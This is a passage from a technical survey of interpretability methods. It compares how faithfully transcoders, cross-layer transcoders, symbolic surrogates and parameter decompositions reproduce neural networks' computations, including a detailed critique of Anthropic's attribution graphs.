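The correct formula was among the candidates but scored lower. Tan and colleagues treat the extra term as a sign of systematic errors in the model's arithmetic. They may be right, but they fitted the formula only to questions and answers, so the fit is not evidence that the model calculates a sine.

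On eight datasets, Tan and colleagues also fitted formulas only near one input at a time and compared them with LIME, a standard method that fits a local linear model. The formulas were generally much more accurate than LIME, but sometimes still inaccurate. For a network that predicts Californian house prices, they beat LIME at all five points tested but did worse than always guessing the local average at three of them.

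Language models can now try to write such surrogates by reading a network's weights. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra small clinical prediction networks containing a planted relationship. Without tools, the model found the relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights, and its surrogates explained 41–89% of the variance. With 3,457 weights, it found a planted interaction in only one of three runs, and its surrogates explained 33–39%. In failed runs, it fitted a linear function around one typical patient, which was correct near that patient but misleading elsewhere.

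### English descriptions in place of an encoder

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested whether one-sentence descriptions of transcoder features say enough to run the network. They trained a skip transcoder with 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time, on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. A language model wrote a description of each feature. Then, for each feature and each test passage:

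1. Llama 3 8B read the description and the passage, and rated from 0 to 10 how active the feature should be on the last token.
2. A calibration step converted the rating into a predicted activation.
3. The 32 highest predictions went into the transcoder's original decoder, and the result went back into Pythia.

Using the transcoder with its actual activations raised Pythia's loss to that of a version trained on 25% of the data. Predicting all the activations from descriptions raised the loss further, to that of a version trained on only 10–15%, which was barely better than setting the MLP's output to zero. A sparse autoencoder on the residual stream gave similar results.

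The trouble is that almost all the features are inactive at any moment, and the predictor has to recognise nearly every one of them as inactive. *Specificity* is the share of inactive features that it gets right. The number of false alarms per token is

(32,768 − 32) × (1 − specificity)

| Specificity | False alarms | Truly active features |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 33 | 32 |
| 99% | 327 | 32 |
| 80% | 6,547 | 32 |

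Paulo and Belrose measured a specificity of around 80%, so thousands of inactive features are wrongly identified as active. Only 32 features can be selected, and each false positive selected in place of one of the 32 correct features adds the wrong vector to the MLP's output.

This also explains how a description can get a good interpretability score and still fail here. The detection test used equal numbers of passages with and without the feature, so a description that is right 80% of the time on both kinds of passage scores 80%. But an average feature is active on only about 1 token in 1,000, so in ordinary text the same description would give roughly 250 false alarms for every correct detection.

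Calibration helped by forcing each feature's predictions to follow the distribution of its true activations. If a feature is active on 0.1% of tokens, only the top 0.1% of its predictions stay above zero. This removed most false alarms but also many correct predictions. The calibration sample was also small, with 10,000 passages in which an average feature would be active only about ten times. When Paulo and Belrose calibrated to the true distribution on the test passages, the rewritten model did beat zeroing. They expect that a larger sample would also help, but the existing one already required 327 million predictions.

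The experiment also moved the cut, because Llama reads the original text, whereas a normal encoder reads the residual stream just before the MLP. The description therefore has to replace everything from the text to the feature's activation, including the earlier layers. Llama, a much larger and equally opaque network, also has to interpret the description.

### Symbolic structures in place of representations

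Other researchers keep the words of the input separate and look for a simple rule that combines them into the network's vectors. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, use a rule from cognitive science called a *tensor product representation*. It describes an input as a set of *fillers*, such as words, each paired with a *role*, such as subject or object. The vector for the whole input is

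E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

fᵢ and rᵢ are learned vectors for a filler and its role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. W rescales the result and b shifts it.

Pairing fillers with roles preserves order. Suppose A is 1 and C is 3, and the role vectors are (1, 0) for first place and (0, 1) for second. If we leave out W and b, "CA" becomes 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), while "AC" becomes (1, 3). Adding the letters without their roles would give 4 for both.

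The researcher has to propose the roles. Local training then finds the vectors, W and b that best match the network's activations, and the rest of the original network runs on the surrogate's output. McCoy and colleagues first tried this on small networks of four designs that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. With roles based on a letter's position from both ends of the list, the networks averaged at least 97% fully correct answers for every combination of design and task. Giving every letter the same role worked poorly. Defining each letter's role by its two neighbours also worked poorly, even though that scheme has 729 roles and the successful one has only 21, so extra parameters alone don't produce a good fit.

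They then tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. They replaced the vectors for the input at every layer, left the vectors for the instructions unchanged, and let the model write its answer. In the best version, each token's vector combined that token with all earlier ones, using roles specific to the task. Average accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the original model's on every task.

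These scores count correct answers, not agreement with the original model. GPT-OSS got only 76% of the syllogisms right, so a surrogate could match its score while making different mistakes. McCoy and colleagues also trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's vector for the final full stop. On complex sentences, this network was right 71% of the time with the original vectors from GPT-OSS's middle layer and 96% with the surrogate's. They suggest that GPT-OSS contains a noisy version of the symbolic structure, and that the surrogate removes the noise. But the noise is part of how GPT-OSS works, so a surrogate without it cannot explain the errors that the noise causes.

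Perturbation tests give stronger evidence. To change the third letter of a list from Z to U, McCoy and colleagues took the original network's vector, subtracted the surrogate's term for "Z in third place" and added its term for "U in third place". In GPT-OSS, they made the model treat −2 + 3 × −4 as −2 + 8 × −4, or moved an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. Editing only the affected word's vectors worked almost as well for changing a word but much less well for moving one, so the original model evidently uses structural information spread across many tokens.

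To check that the surrogate had not just memorised a vector for each pair of filler and role, they also left some pairs, such as C in third place, out of its training and tested it on inputs containing them. When several new pairs appeared together, the surrogate for GPT-OSS did substantially better than chance on every task except arithmetic.

These results concern what the vectors contain. McCoy and colleagues leave open how the network produces vectors with this structure, and they do not claim that it calculates tensor products. For the best results on GPT-OSS, a parser written for each task supplied the roles, so the surrogate received information that GPT-OSS has to compute, such as which word is the subject. Each layer's equation is also fitted separately and starts from the words and their roles. The equations for layers 9 and 10 may therefore both be accurate without describing how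 layer 10 computes its vectors from those of layer 9.

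## Replacing every MLP at once

To explain how a model gets from its input to its answer, researchers have to follow a computation through many layers. If they replace only one MLP with a transcoder, they can follow the computation only as far as the next original MLP. They therefore often replace all the MLPs and leave attention as it was. Surrogates that each work well alone can still fail together, because their errors build up from layer to layer. Later surrogates can also cancel the errors of earlier ones, in which case the set works for the wrong reason.

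### Three ways to test a set of surrogates

Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish three tests:

- **Single-layer:** replace one MLP, keep all the others, and repeat for each layer.
- **Clean-input:** replace every MLP, but give each surrogate the activations that its MLP receives in the original model. The original has to run alongside to supply them.
- **Error-propagating:** replace every MLP and let each surrogate read the residual stream that the earlier surrogates have altered. Only in this test does the replacement model run by itself.

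A small example shows how the results can differ. Suppose the residual stream is a single number h that starts at 1. Layer 1 adds h, which gives 2, and layer 2 adds h², which gives 6. Surrogate 1 adds slightly too little, 0.9h. One candidate for surrogate 2, fitted locally, adds 4h − 4, the tangent to h² at h = 2. The other candidate adds 4h − 3.5.

| Test | Surrogate 2 receives | Output with 4h − 4 | Output with 4h − 3.5 |
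|---|---|---|---|
| Only layer 2 replaced | 2 | 1 + 1 + 4 = 6.0 | 1 + 1 + 4.5 = 6.5 |
| Clean-input | 2 | 1 + 0.9 + 4 = 5.9 | 1 + 0.9 + 4.5 = 6.4 |
| Error-propagating | 1.9 | 1 + 0.9 + 3.6 = 5.5 | 1 + 0.9 + 4.1 = 6.0 |

The locally fitted surrogate does worst in the error-propagating test, but the error starts in surrogate 1, which leaves the stream at 1.9, 0.1 too low. Given 1.9, the original layer 2 would have added 3.61, almost the same as the surrogate's 3.6. Layer 2 has a slope of about 4 at this point, so it adds about 0.4 less than it should, and the output ends up 0.5 too low. A faithful surrogate for layer 2 has to amplify the error in the same way.

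The other candidate gives exactly the right answer in the error-propagating test because its extra 0.5 cancels the error. The other two tests show that it is a worse model of layer 2, but someone who ran only the error-propagating test would choose it.

### Surrogates that compensate for one another

Bushnaq and colleagues ran all three tests on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They trained sets of transcoders for its MLPs, with an average of 8, 16 or 32 features active in each layer. They trained each set end to end in one of three ways: together on clean inputs, together with errors passing from layer to layer, or one layer at a time with the rest of the model intact. The table shows how much the model's loss increased from 2.71, its value before any replacement.

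| How the transcoders trained | Single-layer test | Clean-input test | Error-propagating test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.13–0.19 | – | 0.56–0.99 |
| Together, on clean inputs | – | 0.18 at best | about 2.9–3.5 |
| Together, with errors passed on | – | about 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |

These differences are very large. The original model's loss of 2.71 means it gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 6.7%. An increase of 0.18 lowers this to 5.6%, while an increase of 3.5 lowers it to 0.2%. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

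Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders trained with errors passed on from earlier transcoders had learned to compensate for those errors. Each one modelled its MLP and the typical errors together, so it failed when the errors were absent. Task-trained stitching has a similar weakness.

Surrogates trained on clean inputs can still compensate for each other's errors, because their outputs add up in the stream. In the example, a surrogate 2 that adds 4h − 3.9 makes up for the missing 0.1, so the total is 6.0 in the clean-input test. When errors are passed on, the total is only 5.6. Transcoders trained on clean inputs also never receive distorted ones during training, which may explain part of their failure.

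The transcoders trained one at a time could not learn to depend on each other, and they degraded least when moved to another test. Four separate increases of 0.13–0.19 would add up to 0.52–0.76, not far below the 0.56–0.99 that Bushnaq and colleagues measured with all four transcoders in place. Most of the joint damage may therefore be the sum of the separate errors, with a smaller part due to errors that grow as they pass through the network. Both parts could be much larger in a deeper model.

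### Training on mixtures of original and surrogate layers

Another way to discourage compensation is to train each surrogate among original layers as well as among other surrogates. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, did this in all 28 layers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They wanted to know what the fine-tuning had changed. In each layer they put back the MLP from before fine-tuning and trained a transcoder T to supply the difference:

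MLP_after(h) ≈ MLP_before(h) + T(h)

Their training loss penalises errors in the final predictions and in the residual stream after every layer. It also includes a *bridging loss* on hybrid runs that start in one model and finish in the other, as in the work on bridges between dense and sparse models. A surrogate that cancels earlier errors does badly when the layers before it are original, because there are no errors to cancel. In the example above, the bridging loss would penalise the output of 6.5 from original layer 1 followed by the compensating surrogate 2.

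To test the result, Hu and colleagues replaced only the first k layers, only the last k, or a single layer. The predictions were always closer to the original model's than when they replaced all 28 layers, and got steadily closer as they kept more of the original layers. When surrogates compensate for each other's errors, keeping more original layers can instead make the predictions worse. In the example, the output is right with both surrogates in place and wrong with only the second.

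When Hu and colleagues trained without the bridging loss, the error in the residual stream stayed low, but predictions under partial replacement became much worse. Evidently, a small average error can still fall in directions that matter to later layers. When Shabalin and Piotrowski added more terms to the trained correction for their pruned MLPs, the layers' outputs got closer to the originals, but the predictions did not improve.

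The surrogates in Hu and colleagues' experiment had an easier task than ordinary transcoders, because the older MLPs still did most of the computation and stayed as opaque as before. With those MLPs and no transcoders, the model's next-token predictions matched the fine-tuned model's 71.5% of the time. Adding transcoders with about 10 active features per layer raised this to 90.8%. Retraining the MLPs directly, which roughly indicates the best score achievable with that training data, reached 91.5%. It is still unknown whether a bridging loss works as well for transcoders that replace whole MLPs.

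### Splitting the original weights instead

Bushnaq and colleagues trace the problem to the design of the surrogates. A transcoder is much wider than the MLP it replaces and often uses a different nonlinear function, so it can perform computations that the MLP could not. Their alternative, *adversarial parameter decomposition*, keeps the original architecture and splits each weight matrix W into simple pieces:

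W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece u_c v_cᵀ reads the activations along one direction, v_c, and writes along one direction, u_c. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. Δ is whatever the pieces leave out, and training keeps it small. A separate neural network then gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. The method aims to meet four conditions:

1. The pieces, together with Δ, add up to the original weights.
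2. As few pieces as possible are important on any input.
3. The output stays the same when any combination of unimportant pieces is weakened or removed.
4. Each piece does as little as possible. A piece that is important on half of all tokens therefore costs more in training than two pieces that are each important on a quarter.

For the third condition, the method gives each piece a strength

m = g + (1 − g)r

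where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength, while a piece with an importance of 0.2 can have any strength from 0.2 to 1. Training compares the model's predictions at these strengths with the original predictions. It chooses some values of r at random and others by an adversarial search, which adjusts r step by step to do as much damage as possible. Random values alone were not enough, because they rarely hit the most harmful combinations.

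The third condition rules out explanations that are just lookup tables. Suppose a decomposition has one piece for every training example, and that piece alone gives the right output for its example. If we keep only the "important" piece each time, the decomposition reproduces every output perfectly but doesn't explain how the network works. When the other pieces are also active, they make the output wrong, so the decomposition fails the condition.

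Transcoders face no such test, and they tend to split one broad feature into several narrow ones as they get larger. In a transcoder with about 4,000 features, 57% of the features had more than one counterpart in a version eight times as large. The comparable figure for parameter decomposition was only 2.7% after an eightfold increase, and it used 6,500–7,000 pieces however many were available.

Bushnaq and colleagues split all 24 weight matrices in the model's layers, including those in attention. About 10,000 pieces were in use, of which 205 on average were important at each token. Applying the decomposition to the MLPs raised the loss by 0.32–0.42 across the three tests. Transcoders did better in the test that matched their training. With 16 active features, for example, transcoders trained on clean inputs raised the loss by 0.23 in the clean-input test, compared with 0.42 for the decomposition.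 Bushnaq and colleagues regard this gap as an expected consequence of faithfulness, since the decomposition has not learned to compensate for one particular pattern of errors.

Replacing one MLP did nearly as much damage as replacing all of them, which makes the stable loss less reassuring than it looks. A perfect surrogate would score close to zero in all three tests, but an imperfect one with independent errors should do much less damage in one layer than in four. Perhaps the pieces left out in different layers work together, so that losing some of them is almost as bad as losing them all. Or the errors in different layers may partly cancel, which would be a mild form of compensation.

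A longer adversarial search also breaks the decomposition. The search may weaken or remove only pieces rated less than fully important, and the table shows the resulting KL divergence from the original model's predictions.

| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most about 10.8. After 160 steps, the altered model does worse than that because it assigns high probability to wrong tokens.

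Bushnaq and colleagues argue that even a good decomposition should not be expected to be completely robust. In a network with superposition, each unused circuit adds a little noise, and most of this noise normally cancels. A search could change the output by removing every circuit whose noise is negative and keeping every one whose noise is positive. They therefore require the search to use the same values of r for a whole batch of 128 text passages, so that it cannot exploit the noise in a single passage. The decomposition fails even with this restriction. They suspect that much greater robustness is possible, but they have no firm rule for how much is enough.

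The method also doesn't find the same pieces each time. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting points and matched each piece or feature with its closest counterpart. The average cosine similarity was 0.81 for locally trained transcoders, but only 0.48 for the pieces' output directions and 0.52 for their input directions. Transcoders trained end to end scored 0.44, so the training target probably explains much of the difference. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has only one correct decomposition, and they consider faithfulness more important than repeatability. Still, if two runs give different pieces, an explanation that depends on one particular piece needs other evidence.

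The network that rates importance is another weak point. It reads the original model's activations at all layers and positions, including those after the piece it is rating. Its ratings could in principle pass on information that the original layer does not have. Varying the strengths at random and adversarially makes this harder, but the ratings still come from an opaque network.

### Fidelity with and without error corrections

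Some studies get rid of error build-up by adding a correction to each surrogate. They run the original model on a prompt, record the difference between each MLP's output and its surrogate's, and add that difference back as a constant:

corrected output = surrogate(h) + [MLP(h) − surrogate(h)]

On that prompt, the corrected model matches the original except for rounding error, which makes it useful for tracing how features affect one another. But the match is no evidence that the surrogate is faithful, because a surrogate that always output zero would match just as well, with the correction supplying the MLP's whole output.

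*DifFRACT* reports results of both kinds for FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator that turns noise into a picture in four steps. The model has 57 blocks, and the first 19 have separate MLPs for text and image. Transcoders replaced both MLPs in the first 16 blocks, 32 MLPs in total. The other 41 blocks, including all 38 that process text and image jointly, kept their original MLPs.

The main test used 512 text prompts and no corrections. Errors could build up through 16 blocks and from step to step, since each step starts from the previous step's result. The final images had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the originals, measured in the compressed form that the model works with. They generally kept the composition and style but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. Comparing these results with those from deleting the 32 MLPs would show how much of this similarity is due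 to the transcoders.

The same test gave 0.84 for a related model, FLUX.1[dev], and 0.92 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. These models take 50 and 40 steps, so more steps did not mean less similar images. However, the transcoders for the image MLPs in Stable Diffusion had 867–2,986 active features per position, compared with 82–605 in FLUX.1[schnell]. The better match may have required a much longer explanation.

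With corrections, the similarity for FLUX.1[schnell] was between 0.985 and 1.000. That test also replaced the MLPs at only one of the four steps, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. The corrections can account for a large share of the computation. When *DifFRACT* traced what activates features in the image part of the model, earlier features accounted for 46% of the total on average and error terms for 30%, though part of that 30% came from cutting the traces short. For features in the text part, earlier features accounted for 84% and error terms for 3.5%.

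The corrected model matches the original by construction, so *DifFRACT* tests it by perturbing the original. It removes one feature's contribution from an MLP's output, measures how much other features change, and compares these changes with the predicted changes. The median rank correlation was 0.69 for the image part and 0.56 for the text part, where 1 would mean the predictions ranked all the effects correctly. This result is better evidence than the near-perfect similarity because the corrections do not guarantee it.

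Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, report a much higher score for language models. They studied systems in which a model extracts facts from conversations, decides whether to add, update or delete stored facts, and answers questions from the store. They replaced every MLP in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with a transcoder. The most likely next token stayed the same in 98.7% of cases for the smallest model and in at least 97.3% for the others. Anthropic's replacement for an 18-layer model matched the original model's most likely next token in half of a harder set of cases.

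Part of this difference comes from the prompts. Mao and colleagues used 50 prompts for each of the three stages, so 98.7% corresponds to about 148 matches out of 150. Each prompt ended with the beginning of a fixed answer format, and at the second stage the requested answer was one of four words: ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE. The test covered only the next token, so the model never had to continue from its own earlier mistakes, as it would when writing a long answer.

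It is also unclear whether the test used corrections. Its description does not mention them, but the replacement model that Mao and colleagues define for tracing features includes them and holds the attention patterns fixed. The KL divergences were only 0.0004 to 0.0026, which would be surprisingly low for transcoders in all 28 to 40 layers without corrections. If the test did use corrections, small rounding differences could explain the few mismatches.

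In the smallest model, Mao and colleagues found no features with a detectable effect on extracting facts or answering from memory. They cite the 98.7% agreement to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. But if the agreement test included corrections, poor transcoders would have scored nearly as high, so the transcoders could have missed features that the model has.

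## Cross-layer transcoders in Anthropic's circuit tracing

The best-known surrogate for every MLP in a model comes from Anthropic, where Ameisen and colleagues used it in 2025 to trace how a language model gets from a prompt to its next word. They studied an 18-layer research model and the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built two replacement models from the same surrogate. The first runs by itself and often disagrees with the original. The second includes error corrections and matches the original exactly, but only on the one prompt it was made for. Their explanations come from the second.

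### Features that write to many layers

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is a single surrogate for all the MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can help rebuild the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The original attention layers stay in place and the CLT has to match every MLP's output, so the network is cut in the same places as with a set of per-layer transcoders. Unlike a per-layer transcoder feature, though, a CLT feature that reads at layer 3 can supply part of the MLP output at layer 10.

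Write x_ℓ for the residual stream at layer ℓ, y_ℓ for the original MLP's output there, and a_ℓ for the activations of the features that read at that layer. Then

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

JumpReLU keeps a number if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. E_ℓ is the encoder matrix for layer ℓ. D_k→ℓ is the decoder matrix that turns the features of layer k into part of the MLP output at layer ℓ, and ŷ_ℓ is the CLT's reconstruction of that output. Training minimises

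Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i tanh(c ‖d_i‖ a_i)

The second sum runs over all features at all layers. The vector d_i concatenates all of feature i's decoder vectors, so its norm measures how much the feature writes in total. The researchers choose the constants λ and c. The transcoder is trained locally, on activations from the original model.

Tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty for a clearly active feature is about λ, and the sum roughly counts active features. A feature that writes to ten layers therefore adds little more to the penalty than one that writes to a single layer, while per-layer transcoders might need ten active features to do the same thing. The penalty thus favors a CLT that merges repeated steps into one feature, though the CLT may also skip steps that the original model takes.

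CLTs have the disadvantage of being much larger than per-layer transcoders. The research model has 17 MLPs, because its first layer has none, so its CLT needs 153 decoder matrices instead of 17. The largest CLT for this model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token across all layers, and a reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active, and an error of 21.7%.

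### The replacement model that runs by itself

To build the full replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP output with ŷ_ℓ and let attention run as usual. This error-propagating test gave the 50% next-token agreement mentioned earlier. That figure is for the largest CLT for the 18-layer model and covers only prompts that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports the result as about 50% of prompts from the Pile, a large collection of text, but omits the filter.

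Smaller CLTs and per-layer transcoders agreed with the original model less often. Keeping the original MLPs but setting weakly active neurons to zero also did worse than the CLT. Work from 2026 complicates these comparisons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski confirmed on Gemma 3 4B that pruned neurons alone make a poor replacement. But with their trained linear correction, pruned neurons predicted better than transcoders in several models, so the neuron baseline in Anthropic's comparison may have been needlessly weak. They mostly tested against per-layer transcoders, so a good cross-layer transcoder might still do better.

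*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compared CLTs with per-layer transcoders in an image model and found little difference in the replacement models' performance. Both stayed close to the original model when they replaced only late layers, but got worse when they replaced every layer at every token position.

### The replacement model for one prompt

A model that disagrees with the original this often is a poor guide to any particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model* for each prompt they want to explain:

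1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record every MLP output, every attention pattern (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and every normalization denominator (the number that the model divides the stream by before a layer reads it).
2. Put the CLT in place of the MLPs, and hold the attention patterns and denominators at their recorded values.
3. At every layer and token, add the reconstruction error y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ as a constant.

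As with the error corrections described earlier, the result matches the original by construction. The added errors make up for whatever the CLT gets wrong, so every layer receives the correct residual stream, and freezing attention and normalization changes nothing on that prompt. The match is therefore not evidence that the CLT works the same way as the MLPs.

A small example shows what the match can hide. Suppose an MLP squares its input h, which is 3 on the prompt, and compare two surrogates, 6h and 2h:

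| | Output at h = 3 | Correction | Corrected output at h = 3 | Corrected output at h = 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, h² | 9 | none | 9 | 9.61 |
| Surrogate 6h | 18 | −9 | 9 | 9.60 |
| Surrogate 2h | 6 | +3 | 9 | 9.20 |

Both corrected surrogates match the original exactly on the prompt itself. When the input changes slightly, only 6h responds almost as the original does, even though its reconstruction error was larger. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it further away.

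Another reason to freeze attention and normalization is that this removes the nonlinear steps in both, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains for the same construction. The only remaining nonlinearities are the features' own thresholds, so the input to each feature is an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors. Like Dunefsky and colleagues' method, this one doesn't explain the attention patterns.

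### From three words to "DAG"

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of these contributions. It has a node for each token of the prompt, each active feature, each error and each likely output token. As in Dunefsky and colleagues' formula for ordinary transcoders, the strength of the edge from feature s to feature t is the activation of s multiplied by a weight:

A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

For a cross-layer transcoder, the weight w from source s to target t is the sum of the effects on t of everything s writes before the layer where t reads, whether it passes directly through the residual stream or through the frozen attention heads.

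In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model has to construct the acronym from the words.

Three features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to "digital" in different capitalisation or contexts. Ameisen and colleagues grouped them by hand into one *supernode* because only the word's first letter matters here. Attention heads carry the output of these features to the end of the prompt, where it activates features that promote a D in the first remaining place in the acronym. In the same way, "Analytics" activates features for an A in the next place, and "Group" activates features for a G after that. All these letter features raise the score of "DAG", both directly and through a feature that promotes the whole string. Other features, active when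 the text is in the middle of an acronym that began with N, also raise its score.

The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it matters mainly through its effect on attention patterns, which the local model holds fixed.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this account in the original model by reversing the sign of one supernode's activations at a time. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for its initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that promote "DA", as expected from the graph. But reversing the feature for an A in second place had only a minor effect on the answer, and they had to set it to −5 times its normal activation to see a clear effect. That supernode contains one feature, while the supernode for a D in first place contains six. They often need interventions this strong, and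 they suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism.

### Errors, pruning and the graph scores

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher can see that an error contributed to a feature but cannot trace the error back any further. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a user disguises a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are errors, so the graph cannot show what led to the refusal.

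Graphs also leave out inactive features, but the suppression of a feature can matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people suppress "can't answer" features. On a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are therefore inactive and missing from the graph. To find them, Ameisen and colleagues had to compare the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

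Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues drop the signs of the edges and scale the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix of edge strengths, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. They keep the most influential nodes until these account for 80% of the total influence on the output, then prune the edges in a similar way with a threshold of 98%. This typically removes about nine nodes in ten. For another acronym prompt, they show how the size of the graph depends on the threshold for nodes:

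| Threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The *completeness score* is the average share of a node's input that does not come from errors, with more weight on influential nodes. The stricter *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to errors. Suppose a token activates one feature, which activates another, which produces the answer, and errors supply 10% of the input at each of the three steps. Completeness is then 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

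CLTs outside Anthropic now reach similar scores. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library for training CLTs, report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Zhuo and colleagues compared four ways of training CLTs for Qwen3-8B on 100 prompts, which they chose with filters modelled on Anthropic's:

| How training limits active features | Active features per token | Reconstruction error | Replacement score | Completeness score |
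|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU with a penalty | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Same number in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| One budget for a whole batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| One budget per token, shared by all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Zhuo and colleagues recommend the last method. JumpReLU, the activation function Anthropic used, left 41% of features permanently inactive in their experiments. However, they paired it with a different penalty from Anthropic's, so the result does not show that Anthropic's own combination is worse.

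The table also shows a weakness of the replacement score. The JumpReLU version had the highest reconstruction error but the second-highest replacement score, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active features. As an extreme case, Shabalin and Piotrowski note that a graph made from all the neurons of the original MLPs would score 1 and explain very little. Both scores also measure how much of the local replacement model's computation runs through features, so they cannot be used to tell whether the original model computes the same values in a different way. Draye and colleagues tried to improve the replacement score directly, but training became unstable.

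### Perturbing both models

Perturbation tests check whether the original model works as the graph suggests, but CLTs complicate these tests. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, the change at layer 2 may itself cause the change at layer 3, so adding the feature's vectors at both layers could count its effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with *constrained patching*. They choose a range of layers, set the MLP outputs in that range to their recorded values plus the intended change, and let only later MLPs respond. They keep attention patterns at their original values throughout.

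In a test on 20 prompts, Anthropic's researchers removed every feature in each prompt's graph, one at a time, and measured how much the activations of later features changed in the original model. Each time, they patched three layers, starting with the layer the feature reads from. The Spearman (rank) correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect, ignoring whether each effect was an increase or a decrease, was 0.72.

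Part of this agreement is automatic. A target feature that reads inside the patched range receives the direct effect the graph predicts, because both calculations use the same decoder and encoder vectors and the same frozen attention. The informative cases are indirect effects, in which one feature changes a second, which then changes a third through MLPs whose outputs are not held fixed. The 0.72 figure combines these cases with the automatic ones.

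*DifFRACT* ran the similar test described earlier on FLUX.1[schnell], using per-layer transcoders, and got lower correlations, especially for the text part of the model. Its test was more demanding in one respect, because it removed features from an otherwise unmodified model, where attention could also respond. But it covered only the 30 most influential features in each graph, and the graphs came from the paper's own case studies. The graphs predicted the few large effects better than the many small ones. In two other image generators, the mean correlations were 0.62 and 0.58.

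Ameisen and colleagues also compared the local replacement model as a whole with the original. They made the same change to both models at one token position, by altering a feature in an earlier layer, adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, or adding a random vector. At each later layer, they subtracted the undisturbed activations to isolate the effect of the change, then compared the effects in the two models. They consider altering an earlier feature the most realistic of the three, since a random vector may point in a direction the model hardly uses.

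One layer after the change, its effects in the original and local models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. With a cosine of 0.8, the error could not be much below 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, so the local model's effect was roughly the right size but pointed in a somewhat different direction. Over further layers, the directions gradually diverged, while the sizes could become very inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the frozen denominators are the cause, since the original model rescales a stream that has grown and the local model does not.

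Even the 0.8 may overstate how faithful the CLT is. If the comparison used residual stream activations, the similarity is higher whatever the CLT does, because the stream also carries the change forward unaltered in both models. This could help explain why Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similarity of only about 0.3 when they compared the responses of a transcoder and its MLP alone, though they used a different model and a per-layer transcoder.

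Larger CLTs reconstructed the MLP outputs better and agreed with the original model's predictions more often, but they did slightly worse on these perturbation tests. Their errors in predicted effect sizes also grew faster. The CLT with the best fit can therefore be slightly less faithful to the original model's mechanism.

### Swapping Texas for California

Individual cases can give clearer evidence than these averages. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

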